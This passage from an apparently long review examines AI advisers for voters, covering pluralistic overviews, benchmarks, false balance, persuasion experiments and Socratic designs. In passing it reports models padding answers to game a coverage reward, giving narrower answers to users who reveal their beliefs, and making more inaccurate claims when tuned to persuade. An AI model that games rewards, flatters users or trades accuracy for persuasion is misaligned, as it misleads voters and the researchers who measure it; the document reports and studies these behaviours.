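probability of "yes" = sum over communities of weight × probability of "yes" given that community's comment.

Suppose the left makes up 40% of the city and the centre and right 30% each, and their probabilities of supporting the tram are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The weighted average is 0.36 + 0.18 + 0.06 = 0.60, which matches the city's opinion.

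*Modular Pluralism* reports that the system's overviews covered 68.5% more values on average, as measured by an entailment model, which estimates whether one text implies another. GPT-4 and five human annotators also chose the more pluralistic of two answers. The system's win rate was higher than that of a model simply instructed to reflect diverse values, by 45.8% with the human annotators and 16.5% with GPT-4. The annotators agreed with each other only moderately. For distributional pluralism, the system came closer than the alternatives to real survey answers from different countries.

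All the comments still pass through one larger model before the user sees them. If that model drops an argument or misstates a cost, it does so for everyone.

Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, trained a single model to produce overviews by itself. Their method has four main steps:

1. Start from a large collection of social situations, each with a list of reference perspectives, and remove perspectives that repeat one another.
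2. Have the model write several answers about each situation, listing its perspectives and then summarising them.
3. Match each listed perspective with at most one reference perspective, and score the answer. Coverage earns up to 1.5 points, uniqueness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2.
4. Adjust the model so that answers scoring above the average for that situation become more likely.

Coverage is the share of reference perspectives that the answer matches, and uniqueness is the share of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct. Suppose the reference list for the tram has five perspectives and an answer matches three of them. Its coverage is 3/5. If the answer lists five perspectives and two are nearly identical, its uniqueness is 4/5. Without the reward for uniqueness, the model's answers kept growing longer during training, which Fu and colleagues interpret as padding to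 raise the coverage score.

A trained model with eight billion parameters scored 47.2 out of 100 on coverage. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored 39.2 when told to give several perspectives, and a version of the system from *Modular Pluralism* also scored 39.2. An entailment model scored the answers. The test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, which gave the trained model an advantage.

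A further weakness is that a language model wrote the reference perspectives and people reviewed them afterwards, so "coverage" means agreement with the resulting list. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that this list may favour the values of majority groups. If several companies trained their advisers on it, the advisers would all tend to omit the same views.

### Asking people whether an answer represents them

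In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked 1,208 Americans three questions each from a set of 60 about politics, values and personal life. Participants wrote down their own view, rated how well eight models' answers represented it, and voted on statements that other participants had written. The researchers grouped people who voted similarly and treated each group as one viewpoint. A model covered a viewpoint if the group rated its answer at least 4 out of 5 on average, and its score was the share of viewpoints it covered.

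Participants expressed six viewpoints on one question, whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights. The most common, held by about 61%, was that stricter laws would reduce violence. An answer that covered only this view and a mixed position held by about 5% would score 2/6, or 0.33. Weighting each viewpoint by its share of supporters would raise the score to about 0.66. The unweighted score therefore rewards a model for including small minorities, while weighting rewards it for satisfying most people.

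The eight models, which included GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3, scored between 0.35 and 0.41. Counting a viewpoint as covered if any of the models represented it would raise the score to only 0.69. On the weighted measure, all but one scored lower than a hypothetical model that covered only the largest viewpoint on every question. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that this may be partly because people in a large group disagree about whether an answer represents them.

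The benchmark also distinguishes coverage from perceived neutrality. Among seven models also included in an earlier study of political slant, those with higher coverage tended to seem more slanted. With so few models, the correlation (−0.41) could easily be due to chance. But the pattern is plausible, because a bland centrist answer can seem neutral while leaving out most of what people think.

Because human ratings are slow and expensive, Poole-Dayan and colleagues also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro predict them. The predictions ranked the models in nearly the same order as people had. Fu and colleagues then used another Gemini model as the judge in an adapted version of the benchmark. Their eight-billion-parameter model, which had a large lead on their own test, scored 0.43 on this one, up from 0.34 before training. GPT-5.4 scored 0.44.

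*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* splits viewpoints from real online discussions into separate claims and checks how many a model's answer covers. Answers covered fewer claims when users revealed their own beliefs, which the paper attributes to sycophancy. A model that passes a test with neutral questions may therefore give a narrower overview to a voter who mentions her party. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) notes that although people supplied the opinions in this benchmark, a model judged whether the answers expressed them.

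### Who decides which views are reasonable?

An overview cannot include every view, so someone has to decide which ones to include. Sorensen and colleagues suggest either surveying a population, grouping the answers and setting a minimum level of support, or having experts filter out unreasonable answers. They accept that developers may impose further restrictions, for instance for safety.

Each method gives power to different people. In the tram example, suppose 3% of residents want to cancel the tram and make all buses free. A 5% threshold would keep this proposal out of every overview, and residents who rely on the adviser might never hear of it. Many policies start with little support, so an adviser that presents only established positions can help keep new ones unpopular. A lower threshold would include the proposal, but it would also lengthen the answer and might let in views that most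 people consider absurd or hateful. If experts decide, they can judge arguments on their merits, but their blind spots then affect every user.

Wu and Bodhwani argue in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) that developers should at least state whose opinions define success. For the tram, the reference group could be the city's voters alone, or it could also include commuters who drive in from outside and cannot vote there. The choice affects which positions count as reasonable and what the odds should be.

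Even when the group is clear, an accurate total can hide large errors. Suppose the city has two districts of equal size. The tram has 90% support in the inner district and 30% in the outer one, which gives 60% overall. A model that swapped the two figures would still report 60%. Wu and Bodhwani use a similar example to show that a model can match a population without representing the groups within it. Researchers seem to have hardly tested whether overviews represent these groups. In Wu and Bodhwani's survey of 70 papers, only four studies of Overton pluralism compared models with a clearly defined group of real people, and none did so separately for countries or social groups.

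Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, judge an answer by whether people on opposing sides would both approve of it, instead of drawing up a list of reasonable views. Approval should be equal on both sides and as high as possible, meaning that no other answer would please one side more without pleasing the other less.

One study tested this with 7,434 Americans and 20 disputed issues, including abortion, immigration and gun control. For each issue, the researchers wrote prompts based on real Reddit posts and collected the usual answers of five models. They also had GPT-5.4 write an answer for each side and a "balanced" answer, which gave each side a short paragraph and ended with a sentence on the trade-offs. Participants did not know which model had written what they read.

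| Answer | Approval on the conservative side | Approval on the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Written for the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Written for the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| GPT-5.4's usual answer | 0.60 | 0.72 |

Approval scores run from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve). People approved of the balanced answer only slightly less than an answer that took their own side. The exception was abortion, where approval was 26% lower among participants on the conservative side.

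This standard lets citizens decide, but it considers only the groups the researchers identify. If they identify two sides, an answer can win high approval from both and still leave out the 3% who want free buses. An answer that both sides like may also repeat a false belief they share. Stray and colleagues suggest that critics on each side will encourage accuracy, but they did not test this.

Stray and colleagues also prefer one information source that everyone trusts to several conflicting sources trusted by mutually hostile groups. A shared source could give citizens a common basis for argument, but it could also lead them all into the same errors. They want several widely trusted models, which would reduce this danger only if the models made different mistakes.

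### False balance on factual questions

Critics of multi-perspective answers object that some questions do not have two reasonable sides. If an adviser gives equal space to climate scientists and to people who call climate change a hoax, it suggests a dispute among experts that does not exist. Researchers call this false balance or "bothsidesism".

Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge the danger, but their definitions do not fully remove it. Under those definitions, human-caused climate change is a correct answer because scientists have established it, but its denial could also count as reasonable if many people believe it. A developer has to decide which rule takes priority.

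Policy disputes often depend on facts that nobody knows yet as well as on values, so an adviser would need to offer several perspectives on both. Stray and colleagues limited their issues to questions of values, asking whether people favour carbon taxes and not whether the climate is changing. In the tram example, the adviser would give one figure for the construction cost and explain why people disagree about whether the tram is worth it. Nobody knows how many drivers would switch to the tram, so the adviser would also have to give a range of forecasts and say how good the evidence for each one is.

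Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support or certainty each answer has, although they note that language models have difficulty doing this. The adviser would also have to make clear whose support it means. If 40% of residents doubt the official cost estimate but nearly all engineers accept it, reporting only the residents' doubts would mislead people about the evidence. Reporting public support may also lead people to adopt a view because it is popular.

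Showing only one side also carries a risk. If an adviser treats a question as settled and the experts turn out to be wrong, all its users will be wrong too, and none of them will have heard the objection. An adviser could instead explain why a rejected view has supporters and what evidence counts against it, so that users can check the conclusion without the two sides being presented as equally likely.

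A study of a news chatbot shows why developers might be tempted by false balance. *News chatbots that present multiple viewpoints tend to earn the trust* (Dolan, 2026) describes Infobot, a chatbot built by Shreya Dubey of the University of Amsterdam and her colleagues. Infobot offered summaries of eight articles about climate change. Four supported mainstream science or climate action, and four opposed action or called climate change a hoax. In experiments with 177 and then 58 people, those with strong conspiracy beliefs trusted the chatbot more than other participants and were more willing to use it again. Dubey warned that presenting multiple viewpoints, which made Infobot appealing, could also legitimise misinformation.

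### Several personas on one screen

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026) propose showing perspectives as separate characters. In their mock-up, a sceptic, an optimist, a fact checker and a philosopher answer side by side, and the user can change how many appear and how much they differ. Ghosh and colleagues argue that one polished answer seems finished and discourages further thought, whereas competing answers force the user to compare them. They draw on multiplayer games, where each role has only part of the information and players must combine what they know.

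Showing a voter several AI personas' views could help her reason for herself, but it does little to make her errors independent of other people's. The personas usually run on the same underlying model. If that model has the wrong cost for a proposed tram, a sceptical persona may call the tram too expensive and an optimistic one may call it a bargain, while both quote the same false figure. The voter could take their agreement on the figure as confirmation. Separate models might disagree about the figure, but four personas of one model don't provide an independent check on it.

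Hearing from several AI agents may also put pressure on the user. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment by Song and others (2025), in which a group of AI agents changed people's opinions on topics such as self-driving cars more than a single agent did. Younger and less educated participants were more susceptible. In one passage, Ghosh and colleagues say that the agents held distinct positions and take the result as support for showing several perspectives. In another, they describe the group as homogeneous and warn of conformity. If the second description is right, the experiment tested a unanimous group and does not show how people respond when the agents disagree.

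Users may also tire of comparing answers or learn to ignore a persona whose objections they can predict. Letting them choose the personas could make matters worse if they pick only critics they find comfortable.

### What do readers learn from these answers?

Ghosh and colleagues say that most work on pluralistic AI relies on automated metrics or expert annotation instead of users' experience. Their review is narrative and, by their own description, selective, so "most" is not based on a count. The studies above support the claim for model-building methods, but less clearly for benchmarks.

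| Study | Who or what judged the answers |
|---|---|
| Lake and colleagues | GPT-4 and measures of word overlap |
| *Modular Pluralism* | An entailment model, GPT-4 and five annotators; survey data for distributional pluralism |
| Fu and colleagues | An entailment model, GPT-5.4 and Gemini |
| Poole-Dayan and colleagues | 1,208 members of the public, then Gemini |
| Stray and colleagues | 7,434 members of the public |

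In the last two studies, thousands of ordinary people rated answers that the researchers had chosen, each in a single session. They did not use an adviser to make a decision of their own, and the ratings do not show whether they understood the issue better afterwards or could defend their views.

Seeking users' approval can even undermine their independent judgment. In Stray and colleagues' study, one participant praised an answer about the minimum wage for raising a point they had not considered, which suggests that it made them think. Another rejected the balanced answer on school vouchers because it included the other side at all. To maximise the second participant's approval, an adviser would have to withhold the opposing reasons.

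The BallotBot experiment in California measured knowledge, confidence and reasons, but it could not show what difference additional perspectives make because both of its groups drew on the same official voter guide. Dubey's team came closer to observing how people use several perspectives, because Infobot recorded which articles they opened and for how long. In the first experiment, people with strong and weak conspiracy beliefs opened similar numbers of mainstream and alternative articles, but those with strong beliefs spent significantly less time reading the mainstream summaries than the alternative ones.

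## Does hearing the strongest opposing case help?

Readers of an overview can skim the views they dislike, as some of Infobot's users did with the mainstream climate summaries. An adviser could instead give a user the strongest opposing case, meaning the best argument against her stated view, in terms that people who hold the opposing view would accept.

### Mill's argument for hearing opponents

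The philosopher John Stuart Mill made the classic argument for hearing the strongest opposing case in *On Liberty* (1859). He argues that even when the prevailing opinion is true, people lose their grasp of why it is true if nobody challenges it: "He who knows only his own side of the case, knows little of that." Someone who does not know the opposing reasons, or cannot answer them, has no ground for preferring either view. She ought to suspend judgment, but in practice she follows an authority or her own inclination. Mill exempts mathematics, where all the argument is on one side. In politics, he thinks, three quarters of the case for any disputed opinion consists of explaining away apparent support for its rivals.

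This is an argument for personal independence, and a voter can gain from hearing her opponents without changing her mind at all.

Mill also says people should hear the opposing case from those who believe it and do their utmost for it, not just from their own teachers with refutations attached. A chatbot that argues either side on request is closer to a devil's advocate, which Mill recommends for questions where no real opponents exist. Political disputes almost always have real opponents, so an adviser would come closer to his standard by quoting the people who hold the view.

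### "Consider the opposite"

In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases arise because people fail to think of possibilities that conflict with their beliefs. They ran one experiment on how people judge new evidence on social issues, where people tend to accept findings that support their views and criticize the rest. They ran another on how people test their first impression of someone's personality.

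The researchers either told participants to consider the opposite or gave them materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable. In both experiments, this reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible. This is probably because most people already think they are being fair, whereas a specific alternative gives them something to check.

These experiments measured reasoning, specifically how evenly people treated evidence. They support the idea behind the design, but they tested a prompt to consider the opposite, which is very different from a ten-minute conversation with a chatbot that argues for the opposing view.

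### What the adviser has to do

The design needs three steps:

1. **Identify the user's view.** Guessing it from her party would often produce an argument against something she does not believe. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had participants describe their position in their own words. A language model summarised it, and participants could correct the summary before the discussion began.
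2. **Build a case its supporters would accept.** Developers can test this by asking the supporters. Current models seem capable of it, since both sides in Stray and colleagues' study largely approved of the answers that GPT-5.4 had written for them.
3. **Show the weak points.** The adviser says which premises are disputed and what the other side would reply.

Suppose a resident supports the tram because it would reduce traffic. The adviser might answer that the same money would buy buses for more districts, that the buses could start running sooner, and that the city could reroute them if demand changed. It would then add that this case relies on an uncertain forecast of how many people would take the bus, and that buses can get stuck in the traffic a tram avoids.

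The adviser should present the full opposing case before discussing its weak points. If it raises them first or interrupts every argument with them, the user hears the case from someone who is already refuting it, which is what Mill objected to. If it never raises them, it has campaigned against the user's view.

### A strong one-sided case is also persuasion

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of how much such arguments change people's views. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political issues. The researchers instructed the models to argue for an assigned position, and participants rated their agreement with it from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

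After conversations lasting about nine minutes, participants had moved an average of 9.4 points towards the model's position compared with a control group. Those who had disagreed at the start, the closest match to a user who hears the case against her own view, moved 15.2 points. A month later, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

A conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and for GPT-4.5 the difference was 52%. An adviser could therefore influence the user less by presenting the opposing case as a short text, but the user could not question it.

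Hackenburg and colleagues also tested eight instructions for persuading people. The most effective one, which told the model to supply plenty of facts and evidence, moved people's views by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness.

More claims often meant worse ones. Under the instruction to use facts, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. The researchers then estimated what the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would do:

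| | Average set-up | Most persuasive set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Shift, all participants | 9.4 points | 15.9 points |
| Shift, those who first disagreed | 15.2 points | 26.5 points |
| Checkable claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.1 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16.0% | 29.7% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives about one inaccurate claim per conversation in the average set-up and between six and seven in the most persuasive one.

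The persuasion does not seem to have depended on the false claims. When the researchers told a Llama model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. The inaccuracy may therefore be a by-product of making so many claims. If so, a developer could require accuracy without weakening the argument.

Defining the "strongest" case as the most persuasive one can make an adviser less accurate. In one test, a second model picked whichever reply it predicted would shift the user's opinion most. This made the open-source models 2.3 points more persuasive and lowered their share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. A developer who rewards an adviser for changing users' opinions would probably get similar results. For Mill's purpose, the strongest case is the one hardest to refute, and fact-checkers and informed supporters can judge that without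 measuring whether it changes anyone's mind.

Hackenburg and colleagues measured participants' attitudes and the accuracy of what the models told them, but not how well participants reasoned.

### When one side's case is better than the other's

Persuasion would matter less for the electorate if the opposing cases cancelled out. Suppose citizens rate the tram from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour), with half the public at 30 and half at 70. Everyone asks the same adviser for the strongest opposing case, so the first group hears the arguments for the tram and the second hears the arguments against it.

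| Opponents move | Supporters move | New ratings | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points up | 5 points down | 35 and 65 | 50 |
| 8 points up | 2 points down | 38 and 68 | 53 |

If both cases are equally effective, the average stays at 50. If the case for the tram is better written and shifts its readers by 8 points, while the case against shifts its readers by 2, the average rises by half the difference, (8 − 2)/2 = 3 points. Every user received the same service, and nobody could notice a bias because each person saw only one of the two cases.

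No one in this example crosses the midpoint, so no votes change. In a real population, ratings would vary within each group. If the two groups' ratings follow bell curves centered on 30 and 70, each with a standard deviation of 15, half the public starts above 50. After the uneven shifts, about 55% would be above 50, which is enough to decide a close vote.

Equally effective cases can also shift the average if the groups differ in size. If 40% of the public is at 30 and 60% is at 70, the average is 54. If everyone moves 5 points towards the other side, it falls to 53. The design favours the minority's position because more people hear the arguments for it.

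If the tram is the better option, honest arguments should move its opponents further than its supporters, so an uneven shift is not always a fault. An adviser that aimed for equal shifts would have to weaken the better case. Auditors therefore need to check the claims in each case and ask each side's supporters whether the adviser has represented their view well. Anthropic's test with paired prompts could help, but its grader is another language model, which may rate the same arguments as convincing.

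A false claim in the case for the tram could also move its opponents too far. A false claim in the case against it could do the same to supporters, but the two effects might not be similar in size.

### Uneven shifts in a real experiment

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* provides a real counterpart to this example. In its second experiment, in November 2025, 6,157 Americans took a side on one of two policies, either raising the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour or letting immigrants who are in the country illegally pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Those who talked with a chatbot about the policy heard the case against the side they had chosen. The figures below are percentage-point increases in the share who ended up on the chatbot's side, compared with people who had no such conversation.

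| Model | Arguing for the policy | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5 | 20.9 | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3 | 20.7 | 9.5 |
| Grok 4 | 16.9 | 7.9 |

All four models were about twice as effective when they argued for the policy, the more liberal position on both issues, as when they argued against it. If an electorate were evenly split and responded to Claude as these participants did, the net movement towards the policy would be about 7 percentage points, though with a wide margin of error.

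The cause of the gap is unclear. The models may argue better for liberal positions, but different people heard the two cases, and opponents of these policies may have been easier to persuade. The choice of issues or the online sample could also explain the gap. The effect on the electorate would be the same whatever the cause, but the cause matters a great deal to someone trying to correct it, because rewriting the arguments won't help if the gap comes from differences between the audiences.

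An earlier experiment in the same research compared chatbots with campaign advertising. On tuition fees, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video of up to a minute. The chatbot conversations took longer than the video, but the result is still a reason to treat an adviser's opposing case as a serious political intervention.

Contrary to Hackenburg and colleagues' findings, the same instruction to use facts and evidence had no overall advantage here. It made Claude and Grok somewhat more persuasive but roughly halved GPT-5's effect, so the link between the volume of information and persuasion may depend on the model.

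A language model also rated the conversations for ten persuasion strategies. Opinions shifted less in conversations where the chatbot admitted uncertainty or acknowledged trade-offs. This is only a correlation, since a chatbot may hedge more when a user resists. If the relationship is causal, an adviser that shows the weak points of the opposing case will also persuade less, which is the purpose of the third step of the design. The model rated the chatbots' methods, and the experiment again measured participants' attitudes, so the results do not show whether anyone reasoned better.

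### Opponents who defy expectations

An argument's apparent source may matter as much as its content. Kim and colleagues assigned 1,983 American Democrats and Republicans to a short conversation with GPT-4.1 about an issue they had chosen. The chatbot presented itself as a member of the participant's own party or the other party, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The surprising combinations are a fellow partisan who disagrees and an opposing partisan who agrees.

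The researchers measured hostility as the gap between how warmly participants felt towards their own party and towards the other, on a scale from 0 to 100. The gap averaged 47.5 points beforehand. Compared with people whose chatbot supported their party and agreed with them, the gap shrank by 5.3 points among those whose chatbot supported the other party but agreed with them, and by 3.1 points among those whose chatbot supported their party but disagreed with them. People whose chatbot supported the other party mainly felt warmer towards that party, while those whose chatbot disagreed with them mainly felt cooler towards their own, which is a less attractive way to reduce polarisation.

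Participants also estimated how far apart the parties stood on the issue. That estimate fell by 9.6 points after a conversation with an opponent who agreed with them and by 4.6 points after one with a fellow partisan who disagreed. This is progress only if the earlier estimates were too high. An invented Republican who supports gun control is not evidence of how many real Republicans do. An adviser could avoid this problem by quoting real dissenters and saying how common they are.

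The conversations had no detectable effect on participants' own positions, which suggests that people can hear an opposing view without moving towards it. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found large shifts. The difference may be because their models were instructed to persuade, or because Kim and colleagues let people discuss an issue they already cared about. After a month, nearly all the effects on hostility and perceived distance had disappeared.

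Kim and colleagues' experiment comes closest of these to observing how people argue. They scored participants' messages for qualities such as how fully participants responded to the chatbot and elaborated their own points. Scores were highest when the chatbot was an opponent that disagreed, the combination most like an ordinary opposing case, although participants enjoyed those conversations less than agreeable ones. But a message can be responsive and elaborate and still rest on a false claim, so the scores measure how people conduct a discussion more than whether their reasons are sound. The experiment's main results concern hostility and perceptions of the parties.

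### Arguing for one's own side, or against it

The user could also make the opposing case herself. Teachers often assign students to argue against their own views, and earlier classroom experiments found that this reduced polarisation. Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, tested whether it also works with a chatbot. (Jianlong Zhu also led the German study of a chatbot for voting advice.)

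Researchers assigned 527 Americans to argue either for or against their own position on a political issue. Most argued with GPT-5.1, which took the side opposite the one they were assigned, and 58 wrote an essay alone. The chatbot either debated to win or discussed the issue to find common ground. In these conversations, participants who argued for their own view heard the opposing case from the chatbot. Those who argued against their own view had to make the opposing case themselves, while the chatbot defended what they actually believed.

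Hearing the opposing case from the chatbot had a larger immediate effect than arguing for it. People who defended their own view moved about a fifth of a standard deviation further towards the other side than people who argued against their own view, and rated the other side's supporters more favourably by about the same amount. Whether the chatbot debated the issue with them or discussed it cooperatively made no significant difference. Among people who argued against their own view, a cooperative discussion reduced hostility more than a debate did.

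People who wrote an essay against their own view alone reported understanding the other side's perspective about half a standard deviation more than people who made the same case to a chatbot. Zhu and colleagues suggest that participants stopped reconsidering their views when an articulate chatbot defended those views. About 17% of those assigned to argue against their own view did not do so at all.

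Two weeks later, the people who had argued against themselves with the chatbot scored slightly higher on a general questionnaire about taking other people's perspectives. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because arguments people produce themselves stay with them longer. The evidence is weak because the analysis was exploratory, a third of the participants had dropped out, and the comparison group had ten people by then.

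The researchers again mostly measured attitudes, hostility and empathy. Participants also reported how much they had reflected critically, and those in debates reported more when they could earn a £1 bonus. But people can feel they have reflected without reasoning well, and the researchers did not test whether participants could answer objections afterwards.

### What happens when users expect bias

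A user who suspects the adviser of bias may resist the opposing case however good it is. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, tested this with 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT was instructed to remain truthful and tried to talk each participant out of such a belief over three rounds.

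Beforehand, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed. A stronger version added true information about political donations and statements by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and a photograph of him with a politician from that party. Other participants read a general notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to correct this, and a control group read nothing.

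| Notice | Fall in agreement with the belief (0–4 scale) | Persuasion lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Bias against the user's party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The general notice made no detectable difference. Like the disclaimers on many chatbots, it described AI systems as helpful tools and not as definitive sources on contested issues. A similar notice under the strongest opposing case would probably do little to make that case less persuasive.

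Participants who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but did not become more dismissive. DiGiuseppe and Robison interpret this as motivated reasoning, in which people look for ways to defend their side, though it may also look like the active contest of reasons that Mill wanted. The experiment measured belief in claims that economists reject, so the warning also made ChatGPT less effective at correcting misconceptions. The experiment also measured how participants argued, but it could not show whether the warning made them more discerning. Testing that would require giving some participants good arguments and others bad ones, then checking whether the warning made them reject more of only the bad ones.

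Warnings can also make the shifts uneven. In the control group, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to think ChatGPT was biased against their party. Suppose that in the tram example only the supporters are warned that the adviser is biased against them, and the warning reduces their shift by 28%, from 5 points to 3.6. The opponents move from 30 to 35 and the supporters from 70 to 66.4, so the average rises from 50 to 50.7, even though the two cases were equally good.

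## Do advisers that ask questions make voters reason for themselves?

In a Socratic mode, the adviser asks questions and tests reasons instead of giving a verdict. The voter therefore has to supply the reasons, whereas an adviser that presents the opposing case supplies them itself.

### How a Socratic mode works

*The Art of Socratic Inquiry* (2026), which concerns therapy chatbots, describes an earlier framework for questioning by language models. Its four stages are formulating a claim, evaluating the evidence, analysing counterarguments and exploring alternatives. An adviser for voters could follow a similar order:

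1. The voter states her first view.
2. The adviser asks for her reasons.
3. It tests those reasons against evidence and a contrary case.
4. It asks what would change her mind.
5. It leaves the conclusion to her.

Suppose a resident tells the adviser that she is leaning towards voting for the city's tram line. It asks why, and she says the tram would cut traffic. It shows her the city's low and high forecasts of how many drivers would switch, and asks which she finds more believable. She had not realised how far apart they were. The adviser then says that the same money would buy buses for more districts, and asks whether cutting traffic is a reason to prefer the tram. She thinks it is, because drivers are more likely to give up their cars for a tram than for a bus. When the adviser asks what would change her mind, she says she would vote no if the low forecast turned out to be more realistic.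 The conversation ends there, and she still has to find out which forecast to believe.

The adviser could also lead her towards voting no by asking different questions. After she mentions traffic, it asks whether she knows that building the tram would close the main shopping street for two years. It asks which shops she would miss, how their owners would survive, and whether traffic would get worse during the works. Then it asks what would make her reconsider. The adviser has said nothing false and has not told her how to vote, but it has asked about the construction and never about the decades in which the tram would run.

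Three features of a Socratic mode could affect a voter's reasoning: she commits to a view before hearing from the adviser, she answers questions, and she gets no verdict. Developers need to know which of these helps, because they have different drawbacks. Stating a first view takes only a sentence, but answering questions takes time, and getting no verdict may leave her uninformed.

### Committing to a view first

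Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested designs that interrupt people's quick judgments so that they think before accepting advice. The idea came from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic pauses are used for the same reason. 199 people in the United States looked at photographs of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

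Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice before seeing the suggestion, click a button to see it, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table combines these three "forcing" designs.

| | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient to replace, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
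| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced overreliance, but people who used them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people who had no AI. They also did no better overall than people who saw the advice immediately. Judging from the averages, they found the right ingredient about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with about 72% for people who saw the advice immediately. The designs may therefore have also made people a little more suspicious of good advice.

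The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment does not show that committing to an answer caused the improvement. Waiting 30 seconds may work equally well, perhaps because people form a guess while they wait. None of the designs asked participants to defend their choice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes the experiment as requiring users to consider why a suggestion might be wrong, but that is a different intervention from those tested.

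A modest fall in overreliance can make the majority much more likely to be right when an adviser is wrong. In the example of 1,001 voters who are each right 55% of the time alone, a fifth might consult the same adviser. If 64% of those 200 follow it when it is wrong, 128 voters copy the error, and the majority is right in about 8% of such cases. If 48% follow it, 96 voters copy the error, and the majority is right in about 43% of cases. But these groups are 12.8% and 9.6% of all voters, both above the 9.1% limit. With the same proportions in an electorate of millions, the majority would almost always be wrong in either case. The 64% and 48% rates come from a task about food, and people may be warier of political advice.

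People can still be persuaded after stating their own view. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, every participant rated a political issue and explained their attitude in writing before talking with a chatbot, yet the conversations still changed opinions by a large amount. The changes might have been larger without that first step, but the experiments had no group that skipped it.

### Being questioned

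In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) asked 204 people to judge whether socially divisive statements were logically valid. The researchers compared the effects of no feedback, an AI's explanation, and similar information phrased as a question. For example, given the claim that a new mayor's policies caused crime because crime rose after she took office, the AI would either explain that the order of two events does not establish that one caused the other, or ask, "If crime rose after the mayor took office, does it follow that her policies caused it?"

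People who received questions were significantly better at recognising flawed statements than those in the other two conditions. MIT Media Lab's *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking*, a summary of the project, reports that the questions also made participants more inclined to check information against other sources.

The AI in this experiment was always correct. Its explanations were therefore a strong alternative to questions, since anyone who believed them would have judged every statement correctly. But the questions were also based on a correct analysis every time, and voters cannot count on that. Participants who received questions also did not see the AI's recommendation, so the benefit could have come from the questions or from the missing recommendation.

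*To Trust or to Think* and *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* both tested brief feedback on single problems, before people began using chatbots for long conversations about politics. No published experiment appears to have repeated either design on political questions with a current model. Newer studies have tested variations of the idea instead, with mixed results.

*Confirmation bias* (2025) comes closest to isolating the effect of questions. Its participants judged whether a language model had answered specialised questions correctly, and some also received a list of AI-written research questions to guide their checking. The list did not improve their judgments overall, and in the first wave of the experiment those who had it did worse on all three main measures of accuracy. The paper suggests that the questions may have divided participants' attention or been poorly chosen. A fixed list cannot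 respond to a person's answers as a conversation can, but the result suggests that extra questions can interfere with someone's own thinking.

A longer study suggests why developers might want a questioning adviser anyway. In *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025) followed 67 people for a month as they judged whether news items were real or fake. A chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o tried to persuade them of the correct answer, which raised their accuracy by about 21 percentage points. When participants then judged new items alone, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower by the fourth week than in the first session. Their accuracy at the start of each session, before they used the chatbot, did not fall significantly, so short-term dependence or tiredness may explain the drop better than a lasting loss of skill.

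Rani and colleagues also looked at how the chatbot had talked to people about the fake items. Guiding questions correlated with slightly lower accuracy while the chatbot was present (r = −0.18, not significant) and higher accuracy once it was gone (r = 0.29, p = 0.047). We would expect this pattern if questions slow people down but teach them something. However, the researchers did not assign the questions at random, and they examined so many conversational strategies that a few would reach this level of significance by chance. The kind of question may also matter, since asking people how confident they were correlated with lower accuracy afterwards (r = −0.42).

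### Being denied an answer

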